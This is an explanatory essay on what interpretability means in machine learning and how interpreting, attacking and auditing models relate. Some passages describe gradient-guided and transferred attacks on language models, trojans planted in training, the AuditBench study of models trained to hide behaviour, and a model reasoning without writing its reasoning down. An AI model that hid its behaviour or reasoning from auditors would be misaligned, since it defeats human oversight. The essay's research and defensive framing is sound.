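# What interpretability means in machine learning, and how tools for interpreting, attacking and auditing models relate

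## Three ways to examine a model

A machine learning model is interpretable, loosely speaking, when people can understand how it works or why it produces its outputs. Researchers disagree about what that understanding consists of and why anyone should want it. Many use "explainability" to mean the same thing as interpretability, but those who distinguish the two usually use "explainability" to mean giving reasons for particular outputs. Attacking and auditing models are closely related to interpreting them and share some of the same tools. Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, while auditors check a model against a standard or search it for behaviour that nobody intended.

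### From inputs to outputs

A machine learning model is a procedure for turning an input into an output, in which the important numbers come from data and not from a programmer. Take a lender that wants to automate its loan decisions. The lender chooses the general form of the rule and runs a training program over records of past loans, and the program adjusts the numbers in the rule until its results fit the records. Suppose training ends with this:

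score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 1.0 × missed payments − 1.2 if the applicant lives in district D

The lender approves scores above 1. An applicant with an income of 50 and one missed payment scores 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 and gets the loan. The same person living in district D scores 0.3, and the lender refuses.

A person can work through this model by hand. Researchers use the term simulatability for the degree to which a person can do that or can predict the output from the input. The formula also shows that a resident of district D needs 24,000 more in income to reach the score of an otherwise identical applicant elsewhere, since 1.2 divided by 0.05 is 24.

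A neural network consists of many artificial neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The first layer works on the network's input, and each later layer works on what earlier layers produced. An image classifier takes in the brightness of the pixels and outputs a score for each possible label. A language model takes in text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers a network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

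Anyone who has a model's file can read every weight. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released language model, has about 70 billion of them. But the weights aren't labelled with meanings like "lives in district D", and what each one does depends on many others. Neurons can be easier to label than weights. Early researchers found some that responded to one recognisable thing, but others did not. The most famous exception, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

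Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set out the best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons. A layer of *n* neurons has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons, with some interference between them. The interference does little harm when most concepts are absent from most inputs. A person who inspects one neuron at a time then sees fragments of unrelated concepts.

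Superposition was close to a consensus view for several years, but it is now in some doubt. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata reports preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained obscure. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for "one thing". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it was adding the word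 "John".

If these results hold up, the parts of a network are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. But understanding individual neurons isn't enough to explain a model's decisions. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so researchers still have to work out how the parts combine.

### What an examiner can get at

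How much of this work someone can do depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrow terms for types of access from software testing and add their own category for information about how developers built and deployed the system.

| Access | What the examiner can use | With the lender's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
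| Black-box | Inputs of the examiner's choice and the outputs they produce | Submit invented applications and note the decisions |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | See the score as well as the decision |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Read the −1.2 |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Find out how the district got into the data, and who knew |

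A gradient, listed in the white-box row, measures how much an output would change if an input or internal number changed very slightly. Attackers and interpreters both rely on gradients heavily.

White-box access allows everything that black-box access does, so the debate is about how much the additional access is worth. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues partly that a system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box examiner must guess which ones matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, arguing that queries give concrete evidence about the system people use. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for every audit without being sufficient for a rigorous one.

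For language models, black-box methods also include reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This written reasoning may become less available. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and gives this as a reason to develop methods that read activations directly.

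### Interpretation

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) broadly defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms a human can understand. Other researchers define the term differently. The paper divides the methods into intrinsic ones, which train a model so that it is easier to study, and post hoc ones, which interpret a model after its training. In the literature, a "post hoc explanation" most often means an account of an output that comes from a separate method rather than from the model's own computation. Almost any account of a neural network needs such a method, whereas the −1.2 can be read directly off the lender's formula.

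Feature attribution, the most familiar kind, scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, the scores come directly from the formula: +2.5 for income, −1.0 for the missed payment and −1.2 for the address, which sum to 0.3. A network doesn't provide such a sum, so many attribution methods take the gradient of the output with respect to each part of the input. For an image, the result is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the influential pixels. Raw gradients can change sharply when the input changes slightly, so methods such as Integrated Gradients average many of them to produce more stable scores.

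A gradient treats the network as a straight line near one input. Räuker and colleagues point out that the explanation is only as good as that approximation and cannot directly establish a cause. Averaging gradients does not obviously fix this. The lender's model is a straight line in income and missed payments, so the method works perfectly on it, but the method is hardly needed for models that simple.

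A sparse autoencoder works on activations. It is a second model, which researchers train to rewrite a list of activations *h* as a weighted sum:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is the strength of that direction for the current input. The autoencoder is trained to make the sum close to the original activations while keeping nearly all of the *f* values at zero. Each input therefore activates only a few "features" from a dictionary that usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, which superposition would otherwise obscure. A person or another language model then names a feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

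Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a small single-layer language model, and researchers have since applied it to much larger ones. Naming the features can be difficult, and the dictionary can have gaps in places nobody predicts. The autoencoder also may not be necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that both autoencoders and attribution methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks whose weights are still random and which have therefore learned nothing.

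Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. According to Bereska and Gavves, its most ambitious form aims at a complete specification of what the network computes, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, and for the lender that specification is one line long.

### Attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Someone attacking the lender's model without seeing the formula could take the approved application, change one entry at a time and resubmit it. Changing the address to district D turns the approval into a refusal, which is a failure if address should not affect a loan decision.

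The attack's success depends on which application the attacker starts with. With one missed payment, changing the district flips the decision only for incomes above 40 and up to 64. An attacker who started with an income of 80 would see an approval in both districts and might conclude that the district doesn't matter. A white-box attacker could find the right range directly, because the formula shows how far each application is from the threshold.

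The same advantage holds for networks, where the search space is vastly larger. Against an image classifier, a white-box attacker computes the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel and changes all the pixels at once, each slightly in the direction that increases the error. Text is harder to attack because words cannot change by a tiny amount, but gradients can still guide a search through substitutions. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues doubt that people or black-box searches would ever find them. Denying attackers white-box access does not always protect a model. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were optimised on an open model and then tried on the closed one.

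Red teaming is the wider practice of searching for inputs that make a model fail or misbehave, by hand or by machine. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built an automated version for language models that they had trained to hide some behaviour. Their program wrote prompts, and sometimes the opening words of the model's reply, to try to make the model confess to that behaviour. A second language model picked out the conversations in which the model confessed, and the researchers used cleaned-up versions of those to train the models to confess less.

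Some failures, such as trojans (also called backdoors), are particularly hard to find this way. A trojan is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model during training so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen output. For example, a dishonest developer at the lender could add a rule that approves any application with an income of exactly 41,337, and thousands of ordinary test applications might never trigger it.

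### Audit, in two senses

An auditor of the lender might begin with the results. Suppose the lender approves 600 of every 1,000 applicants from outside district D but 300 of every 1,000 from inside it, which is half the rate. With records of who later repaid, the auditor could also compare error rates, such as the share of creditworthy people in each district whom the model would have turned away. The auditor needs a standard to call any such gap unacceptable. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) mentions the four-fifths rule from hiring, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect when it falls below 80% of the most favoured group's. The 50% in this example is well below that threshold, but the rule is for hiring, and lending has its own rules.

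The purpose of an audit, in the older sense, is accountability. Birhane and colleagues define it as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations. The auditors must be operationally separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. In a standard example, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites this audit for revealing systemic bias against defendants of colour.

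In AI safety research, "auditing" has a second meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues use "alignment auditing" for the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, a technical search that developers can carry out on their own models. Researchers often practise with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and others try to discover it. Anthropic has also used such searches to investigate unplanned behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers studied the problem with a tool that translates activations into sentences. Those sentences repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, which led the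 researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

The lender's own engineers would be doing an alignment audit if they searched the model for rules nobody had asked for and found the district term. An outside body that compared approval rates and published the gap would be doing an independent audit. One investigation can be both, but neither implies the other, and accountability researchers disagree about who counts as independent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third parties with deep access to confidential information to check the claims of leading AI companies. An outside firm under contract to the company would fit that description, but Birhane and colleagues would call it an internal auditor because they reserve "external" for auditors with no contract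 with the target. Practice falls short of both standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

In the lender example, almost anyone would say that the person who read the −1.2 has interpreted the model. The attacker never saw that number but knows that the decision can depend on an address. An auditor who compared applicants with equal incomes and equal payment records would come close to the same conclusion from the approvals alone. Which of these counts as interpreting the model, and does the answer matter if any of them could lead the lender to remove the district term?

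## The case that interpretability has no single meaning

Whether the attacker and the auditor interpreted the lender's model depends on what "interpret" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the best-known paper on this question, concludes that researchers use the word for several different things. Lipton looked at papers that called their models interpretable and found that few defined the term. The papers also disagreed about why anyone should want interpretability and about which properties of a model provide it. Lipton therefore concluded that they did not share even an unwritten definition, and that their claims of interpretability only sounded scientific.

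### Five motives

A standard test of a model needs only its predictions and the right answers. People who also ask for an interpretation must care about something the test leaves out, often because nobody knows how to express it as a formula. For example, an employer may want a hiring model to be productive, legal and ethical, but no one can write a function that measures ethics. Lipton finds five such motives for wanting interpretations in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

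If trust means confidence that a model will predict accurately, a good test result should be enough, and interpretation adds nothing. Trust could also mean a feeling of ease, which an explanation might produce without serving any other purpose. A more demanding kind of trust is confidence that the model will serve people's real aims where those differ from its training objective. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Its forecasts may be accurate and still reflect racial bias in the data, and the extra patrols can keep a cycle of incarceration going in the same neighbourhoods.

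Trust may also mean willingness to hand over control, and that depends on *which* cases the model gets wrong. Suppose two diagnostic models each misdiagnose 5 patients in 100. If doctors would have misdiagnosed the same 5 patients as the first model, replacing them with it adds no misdiagnoses. If doctors would have diagnosed the second model's 5 correctly, it is worth keeping a doctor involved. Anyone with records of the errors can tell the models apart without looking inside them.

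Researchers also hope that models will reveal causes. But a predictive model learns associations, and an unrecorded factor may cause both of the things it associates. The lender's model might give district D a weight of −1.2 because a large employer there closed during the years the records cover. An applicant who moved away would then gain 1.2 points without becoming more likely to repay. The weight can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes an experiment or strong assumptions about where the data came from.

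Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might treat them less aggressively, and the prediction would no longer hold. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably be suspicious, so a readable model has an advantage here.

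It has less of an advantage when people adapt to the model. The credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which is similar to the lender's formula, and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can still improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending the same as before. Readable weights don't prevent this, and a borrower who saw them would know what to change. Lipton also places adversarial examples under transferability, since they too are unlike the training data.

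Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. Lipton compares a bare prediction to the advice of a supervisor who, asked where a student should submit a paper, names one conference and says no more. The supervisor may be right, but the student can't combine that answer with what they already know. Extra information can be useful without describing how the model works. For example, a diagnostic model could show a doctor similar past cases, and the natural test would be whether doctors make better decisions with those cases than without them.

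The last motive is fairness. Accuracy scores give little assurance that a model does not discriminate, so people concerned about discrimination often ask for an interpretable one. Lipton's 2016 paper connects this to European Union rules suggesting that people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. To make a decision contestable, an explanation would have to rest on claims that could be proved false, and there would have to be some way to change the decision if they were. The lender in our example refused the applicant in district D, who scored 0.3. If the explanation includes one missed payment, and the applicant proves that the bank recorded it by mistake, the score rises to 1.3 and the lender must approve the loan. If the explanation only listed payment history as "important", the applicant would have nothing to disprove. Lipton noted that little published work on interpretability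 dealt with contestability. The 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* drops the two conditions on explanations.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton sorts the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable into transparency, which is about how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from it. A model can be transparent as a whole, in its parts, or in the way it learns.

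Simulatability, the strictest kind, requires that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but human limits narrow its range to a few orders of magnitude. If each multiplication takes 10 seconds, a linear model with 10,000 inputs would take almost 28 hours per prediction. A small neural network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of five neurons and one output has 55 weights, so its multiplications would take about nine minutes.

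Simulatability can also mean either being able to follow a single prediction or being able to grasp the whole model. A decision tree makes each prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, yet each prediction needs only 20 answers, so someone could easily follow one prediction without ever grasping the whole tree. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because a big enough linear model, list of rules or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

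Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for every input, weight and calculation in the model. The lender's formula meets this requirement, but it wouldn't if one of its inputs were the logarithm of the debt ratio multiplied by the age of the oldest account, because no one has an intuition about what the weight on that quantity should be.

Plain inputs can be misleading too. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model includes. Suppose that 2,000 people catch flu at these rates:

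| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Younger people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) |

A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +2.2 percentage points. When age group is added as a second input, the weight on vaccination becomes −3.5. Both weights are calculated correctly. The first is positive because older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. Someone who read only that weight might conclude that the vaccine causes flu, even though vaccinated people catch it less often in both age groups.

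Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on a new dataset. No such guarantee existed for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. Such a proof may somewhat reassure an engineer whose system retrains every night, but it doesn't explain why a lender refused a particular applicant.

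Lipton uses these distinctions to argue that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need heavily engineered inputs, whereas deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. In earlier work on clinical records, Lipton and colleagues found that linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only by losing decomposability.

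This argument is a weak defence of large networks. Lipton's definition of decomposability covers weights and calculations as well as inputs, and a network that takes in ordinary pixels or words satisfies only the part about inputs. The fact that a tiny network is simulatable also doesn't make one with billions of weights simulatable. But Lipton does establish that the type of model alone doesn't determine which of two models is more interpretable. The answer also depends on their size and inputs, and on the kind of transparency someone needs.

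### Explanations after training

A post-hoc explanation can give people useful information without showing how the model works. Lipton describes four common forms.

In one system, a program learned to play a game and a second model learned to describe the program's strategy in words. Training rewarded the second model for matching human players' explanations, so its own explanations could sound like a good player's and still misdescribe what the program was doing.

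Some visualisation methods plot a model's activations as points in two dimensions, with similar inputs close together. Others alter an image until certain neurons respond strongly. When researchers did this with one image classifier, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training data contained many animals.

Saliency maps and LIME are both local approximations. LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near one input. In his 2018 revision, Lipton questions whether, for models that have gradients, LIME adds anything beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient. For images, LIME's result also depends on how the user divides the picture into regions.

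A program can explain a model's prediction by finding the training examples whose activations are closest to those of the new case. To justify calling a tumour malignant, it might show other malignant tumours that the model represents similarly, much as doctors refer to case studies.

In the 2018 revision, Lipton complains that researchers discuss the form and appeal of explanations, particularly text and visualisations, but have no rigorous standard for whether they are correct. Some avoid the problem by asking people which explanations they prefer, but a developer who optimises explanations to satisfy people may end up with ones that are plausible and false. Lipton compares this to hiring and college admissions, where people have often used "leadership" or "originality" to disguise discrimination. Méloux and colleagues make the worry more concrete with their finding that some methods produce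 plausible explanations of untrained networks.

Lipton admits that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers applied to language models years later, fit both categories. They are post-hoc because researchers train them as separate models after the original network is trained. But they are meant to break that network into parts that each have a meaning, and this decomposability is a form of transparency.

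The properties and the motives often don't match. A person can simulate the lender's formula perfectly and learn nothing about why people in district D default. Similar past cases may help a doctor decide without revealing anything about the model's calculations. People can also trust a model, in the sense of expecting it to be accurate, even if it has none of these properties.

### Whose needs count

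A year later, Lipton (2017) turned from what researchers mean by interpretability to what other people want from it. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* takes its title from an imagined researcher who says that doctors will reject a neural network's cancer diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. Lipton replies that few researchers have asked doctors what they would reject, or what they would accept instead. As a result, papers offer technical solutions before anyone has specified the problem, and sometimes the only evidence that a model is interpretable is an attractive picture.

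Asking would also reveal demands that no method can meet. If people insist that whoever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, no explanation can make a model acceptable to them when it has only learned to match inputs to outputs. The lender's one-line formula doesn't understand loans either, so the opacity of neural networks isn't the problem in that case. Lipton thinks people often blame neural networks for problems shared by all models that only match inputs to outputs, including the failure to separate essential from accidental correlations.

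Sceptics of the whole field ask why models should have to be interpretable when human decision-makers are not. Lipton answers that people who say this still ask others to explain themselves, and that humans can explain their actions using a rich knowledge of how the world works. The answer to "is it interpretable?" is almost reversed between a person and a linear model:

| Sense of "interpretable" | Linear model | Human decision-maker |
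| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Yes | No |
| Gives verbal explanations | Perhaps, with a post-hoc method | Yes |
| Explains which workings of the world the decision depends on | No | Yes, though people can lie or leave things out |

Lipton warned in the original paper that winning doctors' trust with transparent models could conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care if those models predict less well. A patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate model even if doctors trust it less. In the lender's case, a refused applicant wants grounds for an appeal, whereas the engineers need to know whether the formula will still work next year. One explanation is unlikely to serve both. Lipton wants researchers to bring these people into the discussion and to "move past the word interpretable" to more specific definitions.

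### Krishnan's stronger claim

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether interpretability is the right goal. Krishnan disputes the common view that machine learning has an important "black box problem" and makes two separate arguments.

The first is that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. An interpretable algorithm is typically defined as one that people can understand. But Pedeferri (2021), in a research summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, points out that this leaves open whether they should understand the prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Krishnan stresses that the causes of an output differ from its justification. Tracing an input's path through a neural network is like answering the question "why did you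 say that?" by describing your neurons firing.

This vagueness also affects technical work. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model is interpretable if it has fewer than 20 weights. It is easy to count a model's weights, but in Krishnan's view nobody can tell whether this standard captures interpretability, because there is no adequate account of the concept to compare it with.

The second argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list three of the ends that Krishnan considers: justifying models, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining models with human judgement. Krishnan argues that people can often achieve such ends without anything like an interpretation. On this view, people who demand interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem, and can easily overlook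 the others. The strength of the argument depends on how good those other solutions are, which differs between the three ends.

Justification is the purpose with the best-developed alternative to interpretability. The philosopher Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from formal methods, performance measurements, the experts' competence and the practices of their field. On this view, nobody has to follow the calculation, just as people can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works.

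Reliability may be enough to justify believing a prediction without being enough to justify acting on it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* therefore separates epistemic from moral justification. Even if the lender's formula had an excellent record of predicting defaults, refusing people because of their address could still be wrong. *Justifiability and AI* makes a related distinction between motivating reasons, which explain an action, and normative reasons, which justify it. The −1.2 completely explains the refusal of the applicant in district D, but it doesn't show that living there is a good reason to refuse anyone.

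Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, take a position close to Krishnan's. They argue that an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is *correct* serves fairness, trust and contestability better than transparency does. This is an alternative to transparency, but less clearly to interpretability, because an account of why a decision is correct would fit among Lipton's post-hoc explanations.

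Beisbart and Räz agree that someone who demands an explanation of a decision probably wants the reasons that justify it, and that giving those reasons does not require a full account of how the model works. But they argue that it still requires *some* explanation of the decision. A lender could hardly defend its grounds for refusing a loan if it could not tell whether the applicant's address had affected the decision.

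An auditor can test for discrimination without access to the formula by comparing the decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in the district. But the auditor, like the attacker, could miss the effect through an unlucky choice of incomes. Yoon and colleagues (2021) describe researchers who got around an algorithm's opacity with large, detailed data sets and some creativity, but add that the inquiry would have been "appreciably easier" with a view of the algorithm's reasoning. So Krishnan is right that an investigation can succeed without interpretation, but it may need data and ingenuity that many auditors don't have.

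Interpretation is harder to replace fully when the aim is to combine a model with human judgement. Comparing past errors, as with the two diagnostic models, can show a hospital where it needs doctors to supervise, but it helps less when a doctor disagrees with the model about a particular patient. If the model relied on a blood test that the doctor knows the laboratory mishandled, the doctor can safely overrule it, but error rates would not show that the model relied on that test. The doctor needs some information about this particular prediction, whether or not people call it an interpretation.

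Beisbart and Räz also think Krishnan is too quick to conclude that interpretability is dispensable because it is only a means. Money is only a means too, yet it would be odd to advise people to forget about it and think only about what they want to buy. Interpretability might be a similar all-purpose means. The lender's formula supports the comparison, because anyone who reads it can see the district term, applicants can find something to contest, and engineers can see what borrowers could manipulate. But the formula is both simulatable and decomposable. The comparison is much weaker for a large network, where a method might supply only one narrow kind of explanation.

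### Whether a qualifier is enough

A word with several meanings can still be useful. Engineers call materials strong even though concrete is strong when squeezed and weak when stretched, and they prevent confusion by stating which strength they measured. Lipton similarly proposes that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should fix a definition and then show that the model meets it. Krishnan also stops short of making a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

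The remedy works when researchers can test for the meaning in question. For example, they can time people as they work through a model, or prove that its training reaches a unique solution. Decomposability is harder to test, because an input that is intuitive to a cardiologist may mean nothing to a patient. Post-hoc explanations are the hardest case, because naming the type of explanation helps little without an agreed way to tell correct explanations from merely plausible ones. Krishnan's first argument is therefore strongest there. The second argument doesn't depend on vagueness, since even a precisely defined property may be unnecessary for the purpose at hand.

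Later writers have taken both routes. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, in *What is Interpretability?* (2021), accept that science has no single notion of interpretation and try to repair the term by separating it from explanation. Stephen Casper, drawing on Krishnan, argues that researchers should judge tools by what engineers can do with them.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work with methods for explaining language-processing models. The researchers asked each of them to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say how the two differ. They had contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 expressed interest, and a referral brought in one more. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, with participants from nine countries. Ten worked in industry and five at universities,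 although the paper elsewhere counts only nine as practitioners.

Ten of the 15 interviewees said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output. Ten also said that explainability means accounting for an output or decision. But seven considered the two words interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have defined interpretability as understanding the model itself. Practitioners used the terms more consistently than academic researchers did, and most interviewees thought that common definitions were important.

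Fifteen people are too few to establish what a profession thinks. Even with a random sample, a result of 10 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 42% to 85%. These participants were volunteers whom the researchers found through existing contacts, referrals and online searches. They received the questions in advance, and asking people to distinguish two words may encourage them to find a distinction. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from the counts. The interviews do show that informed people still disagreed about the term eight years after Lipton's first paper, though many leaned towards the same meaning.

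The interviewees' tools did not match that meaning. All 15 had used LIME or SHAP, which Dhaini and colleagues describe as methods that change words in the input and measure the effect on the prediction. These methods can help explain an output, but they don't directly reveal the inner workings that ten interviewees associated with interpretability. Eleven said their methods were insufficient for their goals. The mismatch may be part of the reason, but the industry experts also complained of heavy computing demands, poorly maintained software and a lack of benchmarks for telling a good explanation from a bad one.

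## Definitions based on human understanding and on internal mechanism

Some practitioners complain that they lack a benchmark for good explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim made the same complaint in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), observing that researchers mostly relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then looked for the most accurate model in the class. Doshi-Velez and Kim agreed with Lipton that the field had no settled definition, but thought that experiments on people could supply one. A later group of researchers defines interpretability by what happens inside the model, whether or not anyone finds it easy to follow.

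### Tests with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable to the extent that someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. They concede that nobody has a formal definition of an explanation, and their wording alone would not satisfy Krishnan. Most of their account concerns how to test claims of interpretability, and they divide these tests into three levels.

| Level of evaluation | Participants | Task | With the lender's model |
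| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | The intended users | Their real work | See whether loan officers catch more wrongful refusals when they have the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Almost anyone | A simplified task | Ask volunteers to predict the decision on an invented application |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A measurement that stands in for the quality of an explanation | Count the terms in the formula |

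Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure the result people want, but they take a lot of time and need experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare a program's explanations with those a human colleague would give.

Human-grounded tests are cheaper. Volunteers can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. The first task is less informative than the other two, which have right answers. It measures which explanations people like, and Lipton worries that an explanation can be pleasing but false. For the refused applicant in district D, who has an income of 50 and one missed payment, a volunteer could correctly answer that the lender would approve the loan if the missed payment came off the record, if the income rose above 64, or if the applicant lived in another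 district.

Krishnan objects that nobody can say whether a count of weights captures interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim would reply that, at the functionally-grounded level, researchers can use the count once experiments have shown that people do better with smaller models. This approach checks the count against human performance, so it doesn't need a finished concept of interpretability. But performance depends on the task. A model might be easy to predict and still not help a loan officer spot mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose collecting results for many tasks and methods in one large table and looking for what similar tasks have in common, such as how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the user cares about one decision or the general pattern. If that worked, it would replace one vague property with several measured ones, which is close to what Lipton recommended.

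They also argue that people need interpretability when a problem is *incompletely specified*, meaning that something people care about is missing from the formal objective. For example, a clinical system might optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep taking the medicine. In safety, the gap is that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify, as when they calculate the likely error in an estimate of a missile's position. They can't quantify a consideration that nobody wrote down. Many systems don't need to be interpretable. Nobody needs an explanation from a machine that sorts mail by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm, or from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in use.

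This account treats interpretability as a means, as Krishnan does, and explains why it can be hard to replace. Where researchers have formalised a criterion, as they have for some kinds of privacy and fairness, they can work on it directly without interpreting the model. But substitutes for interpretation usually need a specification, and the hard cases lack one. For example, an auditor has to think of districts as something to test before checking whether the lender's model treats district D differently.

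### Models built to be readable

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build models that people can read from the start. Rudin calls such models "interpretable" and uses "explainable" for a black box paired with a second model that imitates it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states that review articles had "universally failed" to separate the two.

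Rudin doesn't offer an all-purpose definition and thinks there cannot be one, because what makes a model readable varies between fields. In practice, developers put constraints on the form of the model. They might allow only a few terms, or require that a higher income never lowers the score. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write the general idea as a constrained optimisation:

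minimise error(*f*), subject to: *f* is interpretable for user *h*

For models made of rules, Rudin turns the condition into a penalty on size, which a computer can calculate:

minimise (share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*)

Size is the number of rules or terms, and λ is the extra error that the developer will accept to make the model one term shorter. Suppose the lender's formula gets 8% of past loans wrong with its three terms, and the best formula without the district gets 8.5% wrong. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.080 + 0.030 = 0.110 with the district and 0.085 + 0.020 = 0.105 without it, so the developer drops the district. If λ is 0.001, the totals are 0.083 and 0.087, so the developer keeps it. The constraint lets people see the district term, but neither calculation includes fairness, so they still have to decide whether the term belongs in the model.

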